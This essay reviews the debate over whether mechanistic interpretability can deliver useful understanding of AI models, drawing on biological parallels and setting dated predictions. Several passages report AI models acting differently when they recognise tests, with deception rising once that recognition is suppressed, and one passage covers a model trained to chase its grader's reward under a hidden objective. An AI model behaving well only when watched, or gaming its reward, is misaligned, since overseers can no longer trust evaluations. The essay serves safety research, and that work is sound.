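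Amodei considered the work urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the same gap. It attributes the five-to-ten-year estimate to AI companies in general but cites only Amodei for it, and his company was investing heavily in interpretability.

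In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended assuming the opposite, that mechanistic interpretability "will not work out". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took a position between the two that December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They saw real but partial progress, and thought near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. Their reasons included superposition, errors in feature dictionaries that showed no sign of disappearing, and the way models compensate for removed parts. They did not rule out that more time and investment would solve these problems.

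Under the pragmatic programme, researchers choose a task that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge their work by results on the task. The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

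This worked in practice, with very little understanding behind it. Like any intervention that pushes a network into an unusual state, it could also have side effects. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to verify that such a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test rather than from a side effect.

### Replies from people who want a full account

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, replied within weeks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to changing a program's settings until it works again. Someone who doesn't know why a fix worked can't tell when it will fail, and future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's.

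He also argued that progress towards full understanding is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small handles the sentence about Mary and John using a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because Gao and colleagues trained those models to be readable. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. In one such test, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and check whether the model still performs as well.

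Gao's next milestone is an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully explained model on the scale of the one OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. A commenter on Gao's post objected that nobody can be certain of even one answer about a model without knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's programme and the pragmatic one if Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain.

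Another critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects to the pragmatic programme's practice of judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure. Nanda's team had partly anticipated this objection. They warned that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and they allowed tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

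### What researchers could do by 2026

Tests like the one on Sonnet 4.5 soon became routine at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company suppressed the model's representation of being tested, and deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier version. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. The system card (the report that accompanies a release) for the next generation, Claude Fable 5, cites interpretability alongside behavioural tests.

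The most discussed result of the year came in July, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the role of this workspace in a language model, without claiming that the model has experiences.

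They began with what the model is ready to say, whether or not it says it. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the activations at the end of the model, now and later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of each word is then:

word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one point, and U is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into words. Averaging separates concepts the model could generally put into words from words it happens to be about to produce. The method is called the Jacobian lens. When a model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7.

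Changing these representations also changed the model's reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and gave "franc" as the country's old currency. But it kept writing in Spanish, so its automatic language processing didn't depend on the representation they had replaced. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of swap as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". It also points out that the representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations, so the lens leaves most of the model unexplained.

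For safety, the most relevant test used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please its automatic grader. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An inspector who didn't might have missed "reward" and "bias", because most of the other words on the list were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

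The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and some of its readings are uninterpretable. Nanda replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and wrote in the commentary that he expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited)" tool for suggesting hypotheses. He predicts many false positives and doesn't expect it to reliably flag everything important, but adds that basically no existing interpretability technique does.

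### Biological cases that ended differently

People cite the genome and the worm's connectome as warnings because those cases disappointed. A forecast based only on them is biased toward pessimism, just as an estimate of how long companies last would be too short if it counted only bankrupt ones.

Biologists had much more success with the genetic code. They learned the structure of DNA in 1953 but still needed to find out how its letters specify amino acids, the parts of a protein. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract an artificial RNA that contained only the letter U, and the extract produced a protein made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. By 1966 biologists had worked out what all 64 three-letter combinations mean. The whole code fits on half a page, and nearly every organism uses it. This was an easy case, however, because each combination has its own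 meaning and biologists could test them separately, while neural network features that share neurons are harder to separate.

By the early 1970s Christian Anfinsen had shown that a protein's amino acid sequence can determine its folded shape, so biologists had all the information they needed for some proteins but couldn't calculate the shape. Roughly half a century later, in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Because AlphaFold 2 is itself a neural network, its predictions came without a short explanation of how proteins fold.

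Connectomes have also become useful faster than the worm's history suggests. Biologists published a full wiring diagram of the adult fly brain in 2024, and by September 2026 Kyllmann and Keesey could list predictions from fly wiring that experiments had confirmed. For example, the wiring of neurons called Dm3 suggested that they help the fly see shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies supported this. Two other kinds of neuron appeared to form a switch between visual signals. Biologists predicted from the wiring that the fly's internal state would affect the switch, and experiments then showed that aggressive behaviour depends on it.

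Choosing successes would bias the forecast in the other direction. It would be fairer to list every system for which biologists obtained a complete parts list before looking at what they learned from each. The list would include a larval sea squirt and a marine worm, whose full connectomes Kyllmann and Keesey mention but hardly anyone uses in this debate.

### No understanding, late understanding or partial understanding

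Biologists learned something valuable from every parts list described here. Even this small set of cases counts against the prediction that interpretability researchers will never understand anything useful. We should discount this evidence somewhat, because people rarely write histories of projects that taught them nothing.

The record is more consistent with the prediction that a full account will come late, but it doesn't guarantee that one will come at all. Deciphering the genetic code took 13 years, and learning to predict protein structure took about 50. Biologists still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour 40 years after its wiring diagram was published. Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead", and the biological record doesn't show that he is wrong.

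Biology's record best supports the prediction that interpretability may produce useful partial understanding without a full account of how networks work. Chalfie and colleagues explained the worm's response to touch in 1985, a year before the complete wiring diagram of its nervous system appeared. Learning how one gene is switched off led to a treatment for sickle-cell disease, and in January 2024 US regulators approved the same treatment for beta thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease.

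But the sickle-cell researchers knew what they wanted to increase and could measure it in a blood sample. People looking for deceptive models lack such a measure, and reducing the signs of deception inside a model may make it honest or only make the signs harder to see. Partial understanding is therefore more likely to help when researchers can check the result by other means.

### Faster experiments on faster-changing models

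Regulators approved Casgevy 15 years after biologists discovered BCL11A's role and ten years after they found the right stretch of DNA to edit. Much of that last decade went into developing the treatment and testing it on patients. A network researcher can edit a model in seconds and test the result on thousands of prompts the same day, so this stage should take far less time in interpretability.

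The time it takes to find a good idea, or to notice a bad one, shrinks less. Seventeen months passed between the first large set of features from a language model and Smith and colleagues' negative results. A model typically holds the lead for about seven weeks, so the lead could have changed ten times in that period. Nanda's team thinks it lost time by measuring how accurately autoencoders copied activations. Faster experiments would not have fixed that mistake, because the measure showed little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

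Human haemoglobin was the same in 2023 as in 2008, so the early findings about BCL11A were still true when the treatment was ready. Findings about language models have to still hold when new models replace the old ones. Nanda's replication is encouraging because it came out with the original paper and used another company's model. However, Google DeepMind notes that newer models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, so researchers have more complicated behaviour to explain. Automation could speed up both interpretability research and the arrival of new models.

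I would therefore not convert biological years into interpretability years at any fixed rate. 

### Results to look for by 2035

Almost any result could count as "useful", so testing each prediction requires a deadline and a comparison with simpler methods.

| Prediction | What would support it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Inspectors who can examine a model's internals find no more planted problems than equally skilled inspectors who can't | End of 2028 |
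| No understanding | Every method still scores zero on Gao's strictest tests, even on a model the size of GPT-1 | End of 2030 |
| Late understanding | Someone fully explains a model the size of GPT-1, and later one the size of GPT-2 | End of 2030 for the first, end of 2035 for the second |
| Useful partial understanding | Two companies each report a serious problem that they first saw inside a model and then confirmed in its behaviour | End of 2027 |
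| Useful partial understanding | Inspectors find more planted problems with tools such as the Jacobian lens, although no method passes Gao's strictest tests | End of 2028 |

Anthropic's goal for 2027 needs a stricter test. An independent group could plant 20 different problems in copies of a recent model, mix in some unaltered copies, and give all the copies to inspectors who don't know which are which. "Most" would mean finding at least 11 of the 20, and "reliably" might mean doing so in nine out of ten inspections with few false alarms. The inspectors would also have to do clearly better with interpretability tools than without them. Given Nanda's assessment in mid-2026, success by the end of 2027 looks unlikely. Failure would be a poor reason to dismiss Amodei's longer-term bet, which runs until 2035.
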